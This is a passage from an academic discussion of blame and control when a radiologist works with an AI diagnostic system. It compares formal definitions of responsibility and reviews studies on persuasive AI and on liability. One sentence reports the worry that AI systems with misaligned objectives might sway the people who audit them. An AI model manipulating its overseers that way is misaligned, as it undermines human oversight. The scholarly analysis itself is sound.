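Philosophers and computer scientists have also tried to define responsibility mathematically. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner begin with what they call an agent's epistemic state, which consists of the probabilities she assigns to different ways the world might work and the value she places on different outcomes. They define a degree of blameworthiness between 0 and 1 as follows:

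1. Take the probability, before the act, that it would lead to the bad outcome, and subtract the probability that some alternative would have led to it. If the result is negative, count it as 0.
2. Reduce the result if the alternative would have been more costly. If the alternative costs *k* more than the act, multiply by (*N* − *k*)/*N*, where *N* is a number larger than any of the costs. A larger *N* makes cost matter less.
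3. Repeat this for every alternative and take the highest figure.

The reduction for cost applies to cases like Bob's. Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and he did nothing. His inaction raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but we don't usually blame people for failing to sacrifice themselves. If *N* is only slightly larger than the cost of Bob's life, his degree of blameworthiness is close to 0.

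In the earlier example with independent errors, the system was right in about 69% of its disagreements with Ana. If Ana believes this, she thinks overriding the system has a 69% chance of leading to a wrong decision about the biopsy and following it has a 31% chance. If the bad outcome is a wrong decision and we ignore costs, her degree of blameworthiness for that outcome when she overrides is 0.69 − 0.31, or 0.38. If she instead believes that she is right in 69% of their disagreements, the subtraction gives −0.38 and her degree of blameworthiness is 0. The result depends on which of them she believes is right more often when they disagree, whether or not that belief is true.

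The late diagnosis is a different outcome, so it needs its own calculation. If a biopsy would certainly find any cancer, sending the patient home raises the chance of a late diagnosis from 0 to Ana's estimate of the chance of cancer. The table uses the estimates from earlier sections, which start from 5% in A and B and 50% in C and D. The 0.38 for variant A matches the previous figure only by coincidence.

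| Variant | What Ana believes about the system | Chance of cancer, as she sees it | Degree of blameworthiness for the late diagnosis, ignoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It is better | 38% | 0.38 |
| B | Its warning is noise | 5% | 0.05 |
| C | It is better | 12% | 0.12 |
| D | It is better (false) | 12% | 0.12 |

These scores match several verdicts that philosophers reach by argument. Overriding a system one knows to be better gets a much worse score than overriding it in ignorance, and C and D get the same score because Ana's beliefs are the same in both. The score in B is not quite 0 because her own reading left some chance of cancer.

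However, Ana can have a positive score without having done anything wrong. In variant A, ordering the biopsy would have given her a degree of blameworthiness of 0.62 for a *needless biopsy*, because she thinks there is a 62% chance that the patient is healthy. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assess each outcome separately, so both of her options have positive scores, and she should have chosen the one with the higher score. The reduction for cost lowers her score only a little. If *N* is 10 and a biopsy costs 2 more than sending the patient home, her score for the late diagnosis falls from 0.38 to about 0.30, and no cost can bring it down to 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept a similar result for the trolley problem, where the person who pulls the lever is fully blameworthy for the one death. They concede that other people might call her responsible for it instead, and "responsible" is the better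 word for what the score measures.

### What a person was trying to do

Because this score ignores motives, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately. Roughly, a person intends to affect something if she would have acted differently had her act been unable to affect it. Of the results she considers possible, she intends the one she values most. A surgeon who removes part of a lung to treat cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, and intends the patient to live. If the patient dies in the operation, the surgeon intended the operation and caused the death, but did not intend the death.

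The test has to be more complicated to handle mixed motives. Suppose Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is having lunch with Sibella. If Louis wants only Rufus dead, the simple test correctly implies that he didn't intend Sibella's death, because he would still have planted the bomb if it couldn't have harmed her. But suppose he wants both of them dead, and either death would be reason enough to plant the bomb. Then he would still have planted it if it could have killed only one of them, whichever one that was, so the simple test implies that he intended neither death. Under the full definition, he intended the outcomes in the smallest *set* such that, if they were all going to turn out the same way whatever he did, he would have had no reason left to prefer planting the bomb. Here that set contains both deaths.

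The definition distinguishes the two radiologists in variant A. If the vain radiologist were guaranteed that her own reading would stand as the official one even if the patient had a biopsy, she would have no further reason to send the patient home, so she was trying to protect her reading. The same guarantee would make no difference to the concerned radiologist, who would change her mind only if the patient were going to avoid the pain anyway. If Ana had both motives and either would have been enough, then, like Louis, she intended both results. She did not intend the late diagnosis in any of these cases, since she would have done the same thing if it had carried no such risk.

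The intentions we attribute to someone can depend on which alternatives we compare the act with. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man can save Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, save George without ruining them, or do nothing. He saves George. Compared with doing nothing, his act shows only an intention to save George. Comparing it with saving Tom and Jim reveals that he was also trying to keep his shoes clean. Similarly, Ana might respond to a warning by asking the patient to come back for another scan in three months. This looks considerate compared with sending the patient home for good, but comparing it with an immediate biopsy may reveal that Ana was trying to avoid admitting that the system was right.

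Intention matters more directly to their definition of praise. They give a person no praise for an outcome she didn't intend, and they usually compare her act only with a default, such as doing nothing or doing what everyone expects. Otherwise Bob would deserve praise for Tom's survival every day he didn't shoot him. They also think an act deserves more praise when it requires a sacrifice. So Ana would earn little praise for ordering a biopsy on the system's advice in a department where everyone follows it. She would earn more in a department where radiologists trust their own readings and mock anyone who doesn't.

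A person can intend a harm and still have a degree of blameworthiness of 0 for it. In a case that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner adapt from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith, who dies. If Jones hadn't, a man called Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith instead. If Jones was certain of this beforehand, he believed that poisoning Smith would make no difference to whether Smith died, so his degree of blameworthiness is 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable, partly because nobody is ever completely certain of such a thing, but it is hard to agree with them, because Jones murdered Smith.

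### Avoiding being a cause

An earlier definition handles such cases better. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, hold a person responsible for an outcome if and only if three conditions are met:

- She chose her act autonomously.
- The act was a causal factor for the outcome.
- She had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

For causation they use the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which Porter and colleagues suggested. Suppose three walkers lift a fallen tree off an injured jogger when two would have been enough. No single walker was needed for the rescue, but each was a necessary member of a pair strong enough to lift the tree, so under this test each helped to cause the rescue.

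Braham and van Hees explain the third condition using "avoidance potential". An alternative has a higher avoidance potential if it gives the person a better chance of not being a *cause* of the outcome, even if the outcome would have happened anyway. They imagine two snipers who shoot the same victim at the same moment. Neither could have saved him, because the other would still have fired, but each could have avoided being one of his killers, so both are responsible.

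The alternative must also be eligible, meaning we could reasonably demand it. A driver who gives up his car at gunpoint is not responsible for the injuries in the bank robbery that follows, because we can't expect him to die for his car. A doctor whose patient had a severe bleeding disorder might likewise not be responsible for failing to order a biopsy. The burden of taking the alternative therefore affects responsibility differently here than it does for Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. A heavy enough burden makes the alternative ineligible and so removes responsibility, while a lighter one has no effect.

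The two definitions disagree about some cases in a radiology department. Suppose a hospital orders a biopsy only if two readers both ask for one. The system recommends a biopsy, but Ana and her colleague each say no, each certain that the other will do the same. Since each believes that their own answer makes no difference to whether the patient gets a biopsy, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition gives each of them a degree of blameworthiness of 0 for the late diagnosis. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner notice the same problem with fishermen who deplete a stock of fish, each believing that the others will overfish. They suggest also assessing the group as if it were a single agent, which could have done otherwise, but leave it to further research how to divide the group's blame. Braham and van Hees's definition gives the right answer without this step, because Ana and her colleague could each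 have avoided being a cause by asking for the biopsy.

Their definition is less helpful with the original four variants. Ana is responsible in all of them under this definition, because in each she chose freely, her choice helped to cause the late diagnosis, and she could have ordered a biopsy. The definition does not allow for degrees of responsibility, so it does not reflect that she knew much more in variant A than in variant B.

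### A bomb with two switches

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, restates both definitions in the same mathematical language and describes a case in which they conflict. In his version of Braham and van Hees's definition, a person is responsible only if she believes she could have made herself less likely to be a cause of the outcome, while his version of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's requires her to believe she could have made the outcome itself less likely.

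Two assassins each control a switch connected to a bomb, which explodes if either switch is on. The bomb has three detonators. One works only if the first switch is on and the second is off, another works only if the second is on and the first is off, and the third works whenever the first is on. The second assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that his partner will turn on the first switch. He turns on the second switch, which makes an explosion certain. His partner leaves the first switch off, and the bomb explodes.

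| The second assassin's choice | Chance of an explosion | Chance that his choice causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the switch on | 100% | 40% |
| Leave it off | 60% | 60% |

The right-hand column is surprising because leaving a switch off can count as a cause of the explosion. If the first switch is on, one of the detonators works only because the second switch is off, so leaving the second off is a cause even though the third detonator would have set off the bomb anyway. The second assassin minimized his chance of being a cause by turning his switch on, so Braham and van Hees's condition excuses him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition does not, because he knowingly raised the chance of an explosion from 60% to 100%.

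Beckers agrees with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner about the bomb, but not about people who are certain that a victim will die whatever they do. If each member of a firing squad is sure that the others will shoot, their condition implies that nobody is responsible for the death, which he finds unacceptable. He therefore combines the two. On his definition, a person who performs an act is responsible for an outcome if the act caused it and she believed that some alternative would have done one of two things:

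- made the outcome less likely, or
- left the outcome equally likely but made her less likely to be a cause of it.

This gives the right verdict on the assassin, the firing squad, and Ana and her colleague. In the original four variants, it implies that Ana is responsible, since she always believed that a biopsy would make a late diagnosis less likely. Braham and van Hees reach the same verdict in those variants.

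Beckers also revises the causal condition. Suppose both snipers fire, but one bullet hits first and the victim collapses, so the other misses. The slower sniper is to blame for trying to kill, but he did not cause the death. Beckers therefore traces causes step by step, from each shot to each bullet's hitting the victim and from there to the death. If the faster sniper does not shoot, tracing alone would count his failure to fire as a cause of the death, because it allows the slower bullet to hit. Beckers avoids this by also requiring that a different action by the same person would not have caused the outcome through the same chain of steps or part of it. He prefers this to the definition of causation that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use, under which someone who loads a gun can count as a cause of a death even if nobody fires that gun.

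Beckers adds a degree of responsibility, which is how much the act raised the chance of the outcome plus some fraction of how much it raised the person's chance of causing it. He leaves the fraction open. If it is one half, Ana's degree in variant A is 0.38 + 0.19 = 0.57. When she is certain that her colleague will say no, the first part is zero and her degree is 0.19. It seems right for her to bear some responsibility in that case, but less than if the patient had depended on her alone.

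### What the definitions leave out

None of these definitions settles whether Ana's beliefs were reasonable. Braham and van Hees recognise that it matters whether a person should have known what would happen, but they set the problem aside by assuming that everyone knows everything except what other people will do. Beckers says the epistemic condition requires, roughly, that the person should have been able to foresee the outcome, but his formal definition uses the probabilities that person actually had. In his earlier slides, *Formalizing the Causal Conditions for Moral Responsibility* (2019), he lists ignoring "epistemic responsibility" among his simplifications and leaves models of a reasonable agent to future work.

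Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner come closest to an answer. They discuss a doctor who honestly believes that a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read a warning about patients with heart disease. They think we should judge him by the probabilities he would have had if he had read it, and their definition lets us use whatever probabilities we consider appropriate. In the version of variant B in which Ana never opened the hospital's report, her degree of blameworthiness for the late diagnosis is 0.05 if we use her own probabilities, but 0.38, the same as in variant A, if we use the ones she would have had after reading the report.

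But the definition doesn't tell us which figure to use, so it leaves the dispute about culpable ignorance unresolved. Someone who thinks blame must trace back to a knowing wrong would choose 0.05 unless Ana knew she ought to read the report, while someone who thinks it is enough that she could and should have known would choose 0.38. If her culpable ignorance partly excuses her, the right figure would lie somewhere in between. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that people will disagree about what probabilities a reasonable person would have.

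The definitions also assess Ana's responsibility for one outcome at a time, with no way to weigh outcomes against each other. But whether she should have ordered a biopsy depends on comparing a late diagnosis with a needless procedure. Beckers says he is defining responsibility, which he considers weaker than blame. An account of blame would also have to consider how good or bad the outcome was, the downsides of the alternatives and possibly what the person intended.

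Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention but keep it separate from blameworthiness because they are unsure how to combine the two. The vain and the concerned radiologist therefore both have a blameworthiness score of 0.38. Under the definition of intention, we can add only that the vain one was trying to protect her reading and the concerned one was trying to spare her patient pain. We need a moral view, such as the quality-of-will account, to conclude that the vain radiologist's aim counts against her.

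A plausible way to combine them would be to start with the risk a person knowingly took without a good enough reason, then blame her more if she took it out of indifference or contempt, and less if she was trying, however clumsily, to help. Multiplying her score by how far she intended the harm would be a mistake, because any reckless person who hoped for the best would score 0. Ana would also score 0 in every variant, since she never intends a late diagnosis.

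## Control-based accounts

Ana was free to order a biopsy in all four variants, and so far that has been enough to say she met the control condition. But imagine a radiologist on a night shift who accepts one of the system's recommendations every twenty seconds. She is also free to order biopsies, yet she hardly seems to control what happens to her patients.

### Guidance control

The best-known control-based account is in John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. They distinguish regulative control, the power to do one thing or another, from guidance control, which a person can have even when only one outcome is possible. In their example, Sally turns right in a driving school's car with dual controls. If she had tried to go anywhere else, the instructor would have turned the car right himself. Sally still guided the car to the right, and Fischer and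 Ravizza think responsibility for an act requires no more control than that. Similarly, a doctor could be responsible for deciding against a biopsy even if, unknown to her, the hospital's software would have cancelled any biopsy she ordered. She might not be responsible for the patient going without one, since that would have happened anyway.

Fischer and Ravizza call the process that produces an act its mechanism. It might be careful deliberation or mere habit. A person has guidance control if the mechanism meets two requirements:

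- It must be her own. She makes it her own by taking responsibility for it, which involves seeing that her choices affect the world and accepting that other people may fairly blame or praise her for them. Behaviour that a hypnotist produces in her does not qualify.
- It must respond to reasons. To test this, we keep the mechanism as it is, imagine situations in which she has good reason to act differently, and ask what she would do. She has to recognise such reasons in a pattern that makes sense, and in at least one of these situations she has to act on them. The demand on action is weaker because people who see what they ought to do and fail to do it are often to blame.

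A radiologist who has always followed the system can still pass the test, even though she has done the same thing whatever the scan showed, because her record covers only the situations she has met so far. Suppose two radiologists have each followed the system on their last thousand scans, and it then clears a patient whose scan shows a mass the size of a plum. The alert radiologist would stop and order a biopsy, while the inattentive one would click "accept" as usual. The alert radiologist had guidance control all along, although she had never needed to use it against the system. The inattentive one lacks it when she clicks, so any blame for a missed cancer has to trace back to how she came to work this way. Guidance control doesn't require deliberation. An experienced driver brakes for a child without deliberating, and an experienced radiologist might notice the mass in the same way.

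Alfred Mele objected that being disposed to act on a reason in a single possible situation is not enough for guidance control. He described a man with agoraphobia who would leave his house if it were on fire, but not for any lesser reason. A radiologist who is terrified of her managers might likewise see many of the system's errors but override it only for a plum-sized mass. By Fischer and Ravizza's test, she has guidance control over everything she signs, which seems too generous. More accurately, a radiologist has control over the kinds of error she would notice and act on. The alert radiologist controls whether the system's blunders reach patients, but perhaps not whether its subtle mistakes do.

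In variant C, Ana did notice a sign of cancer, so we have to ask whether a stronger one would have changed what she did. If she would have ordered a biopsy had she been 90% sure, her deference responded to reasons. If she had committed to following the system however sure she felt, a stronger suspicion would have made no difference. She might still have responded to other things, such as last year's date on the images or news that the system had become less accurate. She would then have had control over whether to keep the commitment, but less control over how she responded to the shadow on this scan.

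### Responsibility gaps

Perhaps nobody has enough control over some harms to be responsible for them. In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. We hold the maker or operator of an ordinary machine responsible because she can know how it will behave. The rules that govern a learning machine change as it operates, so nobody can fully predict its behavior, and blaming anyone for that behavior would be unjust. Matthias concluded that we must either give up such machines or accept that our usual ways of assigning responsibility will fail.

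A harm can have no culprit without creating a responsibility gap. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) compare two people who are harmed. An automated hiring system ranks April, a Black woman, last because of her race and gender, while Berta is harmed in a natural disaster. Berta has nobody to blame, but April seems entitled to blame someone because many people set up and used the system that wronged her. Baum and colleagues also want someone to be responsible because people who can expect blame will decide more carefully.

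But harm caused by something people made does not always call for blame. A well-tested vaccine may seriously injure a few people, and we don't usually think anyone should be blamed. If a carefully tested system misses a patient's cancer, the patient is in much the same position as someone injured by the vaccine. April's complaint is stronger because discrimination is a wrong as well as a harm.

One way to deny the responsibility gap is to trace the blame to whoever built, bought or approved the system. Baum and colleagues think this often fails. So many people contribute to a system that it may be impossible to tell who was at fault for a particular output, and perhaps none of them could have foreseen it. Even the least biased hiring system possible might treat a few applicants unfairly, and its developers would have done nothing wrong. Someone who denies the gap can accept all this and reply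 that if everyone took proper care, perhaps nobody is to blame and nobody should be, and the victim should receive compensation instead.

Kiener argues that there is too much responsibility rather than too little. In one of his examples, Carol designs software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan fits the car with tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. Neither choice would have caused a crash alone, but together they do. Kiener thinks Carol and Dan are both answerable for the whole crash, because responsibility does not have to be divided among people. Testers, regulators and designers may owe the victim an answer too, and those who contributed more may have a stronger obligation to give one. A person is not answerable if their actions would have caused the harm only had someone else's not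 caused it. So Ana, the developers and the managers who bought the system might all owe her patient an explanation, but a colleague who never saw the scan would not, even if they would have misread it.

Kiener is talking about answerability without fault, so this does not close the gap that Matthias described. A patient could receive honest explanations and still have nobody it would be fitting to resent. The explanations may also be poor. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, point out that doctors who lose control over a system may be less able to justify their decisions to patients, which is a problem even when nobody wants to assign blame.

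### Meaningful human control

If people lack control over AI systems, perhaps engineers and managers can arrange for someone to have it. The term "meaningful human control" became popular in debates about autonomous weapons. Many states agreed that people should keep control over the use of force, but policymakers had no detailed theory of such control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed one from Fischer and Ravizza's account. Van den Hoven had earlier argued that computer users could be epistemically enslaved.

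Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that being "in the loop" is not enough, since a person's task might be to press a button whenever a light goes on. Nor is it enough that her deliberate acts affect the outcome, if she cannot appreciate what the system is really capable of. They propose two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
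- **Tracing.** It must always be possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. As Pozzi and Santoni de Sio put it, this person must be able to understand the system's real capabilities and must be aware of her moral responsibility for what it does.

A very accurate system can fail the tracking condition. Suppose the radiologists believe a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a needless biopsy, but the developers set the system to treat the two errors as equally bad. Its recommendations then don't respond to the radiologists' reasons. According to the University of York's *How AI might be throwing moral responsibility in healthcare off balance* (2020), such failures are hard to avoid. If an AI system advises giving more fluids to a patient with sepsis, the advice may not reflect everything the clinicians are trying to achieve, because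 nobody can fully specify the intentions behind such a complex treatment.

A clinician can sometimes supply what the software lacks, so that the two together meet the condition. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that patients' reasons should count too. If Ana's patient had a painful infection after her last biopsy, and neither the system nor Ana can take this into account, the patient has lost some control over her own care.

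The tracing condition requires knowledge of the system's capabilities. In variant B, Ana has no idea how good the system is, so we cannot trace the outcome to her, no matter how free she was to order a biopsy. She also fails the requirement in variant D, where she is mistaken about the system's capabilities. She can meet it in A and C, but this does not by itself make her blameworthy, since she may have done nothing wrong in C. Someone else can also meet the tracing condition in her place. Even in variant B, the hospital could meet it if the head of the department knew the system's record and accepted responsibility for how the radiologists used it.

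### Seeing the system's reasons

Baum and colleagues are less hopeful about tracing responsibility to people further from the decision, so they usually want a person to make the final decision. They argue that this person can be directly responsible for the decision only if she has access to an explanation of the system's recommendation. In their example, a hiring system advises Herbert, a human resources manager, to reject April. He follows the recommendation because he reasonably trusts the system's accreditation, but the system is biased against Black women. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but is not in a position to know that he is discriminating against her, so he is responsible for the rejection but not for the discrimination.

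In another version, Herbert disagrees with the system. He thinks April is one of the three best applicants, for good but inconclusive reasons such as her grades and work experience, but the system leaves her out of its top three. Baum and colleagues then argue as follows:

1. Herbert cannot tell whether the system is biased or has spotted something he missed. Perhaps people with April's combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs.
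2. He therefore cannot weigh the system's reasons against his own, and his decision will be arbitrary whichever way he goes.
3. This means he cannot steer his decision toward his goal. The same would be true if he wanted to damage the company by hiring someone unsuitable.
4. So he does not know what he is doing under the descriptions that matter, and he is not directly responsible for it.

They add that if Herbert had agreed with the system, its recommendation would have been pointless. An unexplained recommendation therefore either makes no difference or undermines the responsibility that Herbert was there to bear.

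Baum and colleagues recommend reason explanations, which name the most relevant information that led to the output. If the system had relied on April's college, hobbies and zip code, such an explanation might prompt Herbert to notice that the college was historically Black and to look more closely.

The weak point in the argument is step 2, because someone who cannot compare reasons may still be able to compare track records. Baum and colleagues concede this in a note, but reply that the person and the system may have equally good records, and that success may be hard to measure in a task like hiring. Neither reply applies to variant A, where biopsies show who had cancer and Ana knows that the system is better. She can choose the option with the lower expected harm, and that choice is not arbitrary.

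The system's recommendations are also useful when they match Ana's judgment. She is much less likely to be wrong in those cases, so she could use the recommendations to decide which scans to show a colleague.

The argument is more convincing when Herbert simply follows the biased system. The rejection is discriminatory because of the reason behind it, so he needs some idea of that reason to know he is discriminating. But a missed cancer is just as harmful whatever led the system to clear the patient. Ana doesn't need to know how the system works to know that she is sending home someone who may well have cancer.

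An explanation would still give Ana more control by helping her contest the system's outputs. Contesting an output requires grounds for doubting it as well as the power to override it. A radiologist who overrides the system whenever its answer annoys her is not responding to reasons. Grounds for doubt may be evidence that the output is false, such as a lump that Ana has felt, or evidence that the system is unreliable in this case, even if its output happens to be right. Devitt (2022), who writes mainly about soldiers who use AI to choose targets, mentions a Covid-19 model that wrongly learned to predict serious illness from whether patients were lying down for their scans. A doctor who knew this could discount a high-risk prediction for a patient who was lying down because of a bad back.

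Devitt concludes that people who cannot engage critically with an AI system's output are not informed enough to be responsible. This is too strong if they know the system's record and ignore a serious warning, but reasonable if they have only its answer and no idea how good it is. Even a well-informed radiologist can do little to contest an output if she has no time to look at the scan or if her objection cannot change the decision.

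### When control makes outcomes worse

A weaker judge who can contest a system's outputs can also add her own mistakes. In the earlier illustration, Ana's discretion raised errors from 100 to 130 per thousand scans. If the hospital gives her the final decision so that someone can be blamed, its patients suffer those thirty extra errors.

Baum and colleagues' point about incentives cannot justify this. If we want people to expect blame because it makes them more careful and so prevents harm, that gives us no reason to prefer an arrangement that causes more harm. Their point about justice is still relevant, but patients might reasonably give up having someone to blame if doing so lowers the chance of an error from 13% to 10%.

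Baum and colleagues accept part of this objection. They think that if self-driving cars proved clearly safer than human drivers, and emergencies left no time to hand over control, it might be best to let the cars decide and leave the responsibility gap open. They expect such exceptions to be limited, for example to cases of extreme time pressure or very low stakes. But reading scans is neither especially rushed nor trivial, and the thirty extra errors matter there too.

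The hospital may be able to have both control and accuracy. In the invented figures used earlier, there were only 95 errors when Ana overrode the system just for a few listed signs, such as images from the wrong year. If the alert radiologist worked this way, the hospital would have someone in control of gross errors and would harm fewer patients. But it could not fairly blame her for subtle errors that it had told her not to second-guess.

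### Moral crumple zones

A hospital might still blame someone who had little real control over a decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The person absorbs the blame and protects the system and the organisations behind it, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside.

TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone* describes a 2019 crash in Florida in which Jeremy Banner's Tesla went under a truck's trailer at full speed. Banner had switched on autopilot ten seconds before the truck turned onto the road ahead. The driver is the obvious person to blame in such a crash, whether or not he had a fair chance to react.

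Baum and colleagues think one advantage of keeping a person in the loop is that she is an easily detectable candidate for blame. Elish's work suggests that this is also a danger, because people may blame her just because she is easy to find. Baum and colleagues can reply that they also require her to have an explanation, but an explanation is of little use to a radiologist with twenty seconds per scan.

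Devitt holds that people are blameworthy only if they understand their situation, can intervene, and have autonomy over their decisions. She fears that militaries will put decent people in positions where they cannot meet these conditions, and that society will punish them while the people who built and deployed the AI systems escape punishment. She calls the decent people "cooked apples", to distinguish them from the "bad apples" who kill civilians deliberately.

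A hospital could tell a radiologist, Ana, that every decision is hers while making it hard for her to reject an AI system's recommendations. It might require her to justify each override in writing, schedule too many scans for her to do this, and never ask why she followed a recommendation. If she then followed a recommendation that was subtly wrong, blaming her would be unjust. She would be a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure she had little control over. However, working with a powerful system does not by itself put her in that position. If she had enough time, noticed that the system had analysed the wrong images and said nothing, she is to blame, though her managers may share the blame.

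### A system that argues better than people do

So far the system has only given Ana recommendations and perhaps explanations, but a system that could talk could also argue with her. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments in which AI systems competed with human persuaders. In the studies of political attitudes, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a persuader. Elite competitive debaters increased agreement by 8.3 points compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, and AI increased it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

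The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from how much information it can supply and how fast. It wrote replies of 294 words on average with almost no delay, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The AI still beat the debaters by 4.1 points after they had practised against it and studied what it would have said in their place. But its lead over these coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at human speed and length.

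These conversations were about policy, and a radiologist knows much more about scans than most people know about policy. AI's lead was only slightly smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0). This is some evidence that knowledge offers limited protection, but none of the experiments tested specialists on decisions in their own field.

A person can change her mind in response to an argument without losing control. If the system points out a feature of the scan that Ana had overlooked, she is responding to a reason. But suppose it talks her out of a biopsy for a patient who turns out to be healthy, and could have done so just as easily if the scan had clearly shown cancer. The advice was good, but Ana, like the inattentive radiologist, would have accepted it even if it had been grossly wrong. A persuasive system can therefore weaken guidance control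 even when its advice is correct, and Ana may not notice because she will feel that she has weighed the arguments.

It is less clear that her mechanism has stopped being her own, as it would under hypnosis. She still uses her ordinary judgment on claims she can examine, even if there are too many to check them all.

Persuasion is also a problem for reason explanations, because a system that can argue for anything can give plausible reasons for a mistake. An explanation therefore helps only if it describes what actually led to the output. In the dermatology trial described earlier, physicians often abandoned a correct answer when they thought a citation supported the system's wrong one. Hackenburg and colleagues mention a more serious worry, that AI systems with misaligned objectives might sway the people who audit them.

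If the system convinces Ana that the chance of cancer is 3% when her evidence supports 12%, she is not aware of the risk she is taking. To blame her, we would need to show that she should have been wary of the system. Perhaps she knew how persuasive it was and skipped an easy precaution, such as recording her own estimate first. The hospital could also limit how much the system writes, though this might keep out information she needs.

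### One condition or two

In many of these cases, Ana loses control because she doesn't know something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, the orthodox view, which Fischer and Ravizza share, is that the control and epistemic conditions are distinct. Mele, Neil Levy, and Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless treat the epistemic condition as part of control instead. A few philosophers, including Gunnar Björnsson and Holly Smith, deny that responsibility has a distinctive epistemic condition.

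Levy combines them because he thinks a person who does wrong unwittingly could have done the right thing only by chance, and so was not free to do it. Nelkin and Rickless similarly doubt that a general ability to act rightly gives someone who unwittingly fails to do so enough control to justify blame. Such a person is like someone trying to open a safe without knowing the combination. She can turn the dial to each of the right numbers, but she has little control over whether the safe opens. The analogy fits variant B imperfectly, since ordering a biopsy as a precaution would not have been a lucky guess, but Ana did not know how much safer it was.

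Randolph Clarke, who defends a capacity view, treats the epistemic and control conditions as separate. One argument for this view is that awareness and responsiveness to reasons can each fail without the other. Suppose that in variant B Ana would have ordered a biopsy immediately if someone had told her about the system's record. Her judgment responds to reasons, and she lacks only a fact. The radiologist who is terrified of her managers sees the system's smaller errors but cannot bring herself to act on them. Someone who prefers a single condition could call both problems a lack of control, but would still have to distinguish them.

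On either view, Ana lacks something in variant B that direct blame requires, unless it is enough that she could and should have known. The dispute matters more for what a hospital means when it promises to keep its radiologists in control. If awareness is part of control, the hospital does not put Ana in control of a system by letting her override it without telling her how good it is. If awareness and control are separate conditions, she has control but lacks the information to use it well. Either way, the hospital should show her the record. The same record would not help the terrified radiologist, who needs protection from her managers.

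## How people assign blame in experiments

Philosophers often support a view about blame by saying that most people would agree with it. Researchers can test such claims by describing a harmful decision to hundreds of people, changing one detail for some of them, and comparing the answers.

Participants' answers show how people assign blame, but they don't establish who is actually to blame. Even if nine in ten participants blamed Ana in variant B, they might all have overlooked that she knew nothing about the system. Their judgments still matter to a radiologist who may face a jury, and to philosophers who, like Rudy, appeal to ordinary judgments about blame.

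In most experiments, researchers ask about blameworthiness only indirectly. They have asked participants whether a doctor's decision was reasonable, whether she should lose a lawsuit, how much money to take from someone, and how to divide responsibility between a person and a machine. People can judge the same act differently depending on which of these questions they are asked.

### Accepting and rejecting a recommendation

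Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked a representative sample of US adults to judge a doctor as jurors might. The patient has ovarian cancer, and an approved AI system in routine use at the hospital recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose. The doctor either follows the recommendation or gives the other dose, and the treatment always harms the patient. Each participant read one of the four versions and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. About 2,000 people took part in March 2020, and the analysis covers 1,356, mainly because many failed comprehension checks.

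Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 Americans and 1,358 Germans (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They also recruited 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table gives the average ratings, with higher numbers meaning more reasonable.

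| What the doctor does | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepts the high dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejects the high dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejects the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints 6.07 as "60.07", which must be a slip on a seven-point scale.)

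In 2020, Americans rated accepting the standard dose 1.90 points higher than rejecting it. This is a large effect (Cohen's *d* = 1.14), with the averages more than one standard deviation apart. When the system recommended the high dose, accepting it still rated higher than rejecting it, but the effect was much smaller (*d* = 0.31).

These comparisons mix the effect of following the system with the effect of giving the standard dose, because a doctor who rejects the standard dose also gives an unusual treatment. We can separate the two effects by comparing doctors who gave the same dose. Following the system raised ratings by 1.22 points both among doctors who gave the standard dose (5.77 − 4.55) and among those who gave the high dose (5.09 − 3.87). Giving the standard dose raised ratings by only 0.68 points, whether or not the doctor followed the system.

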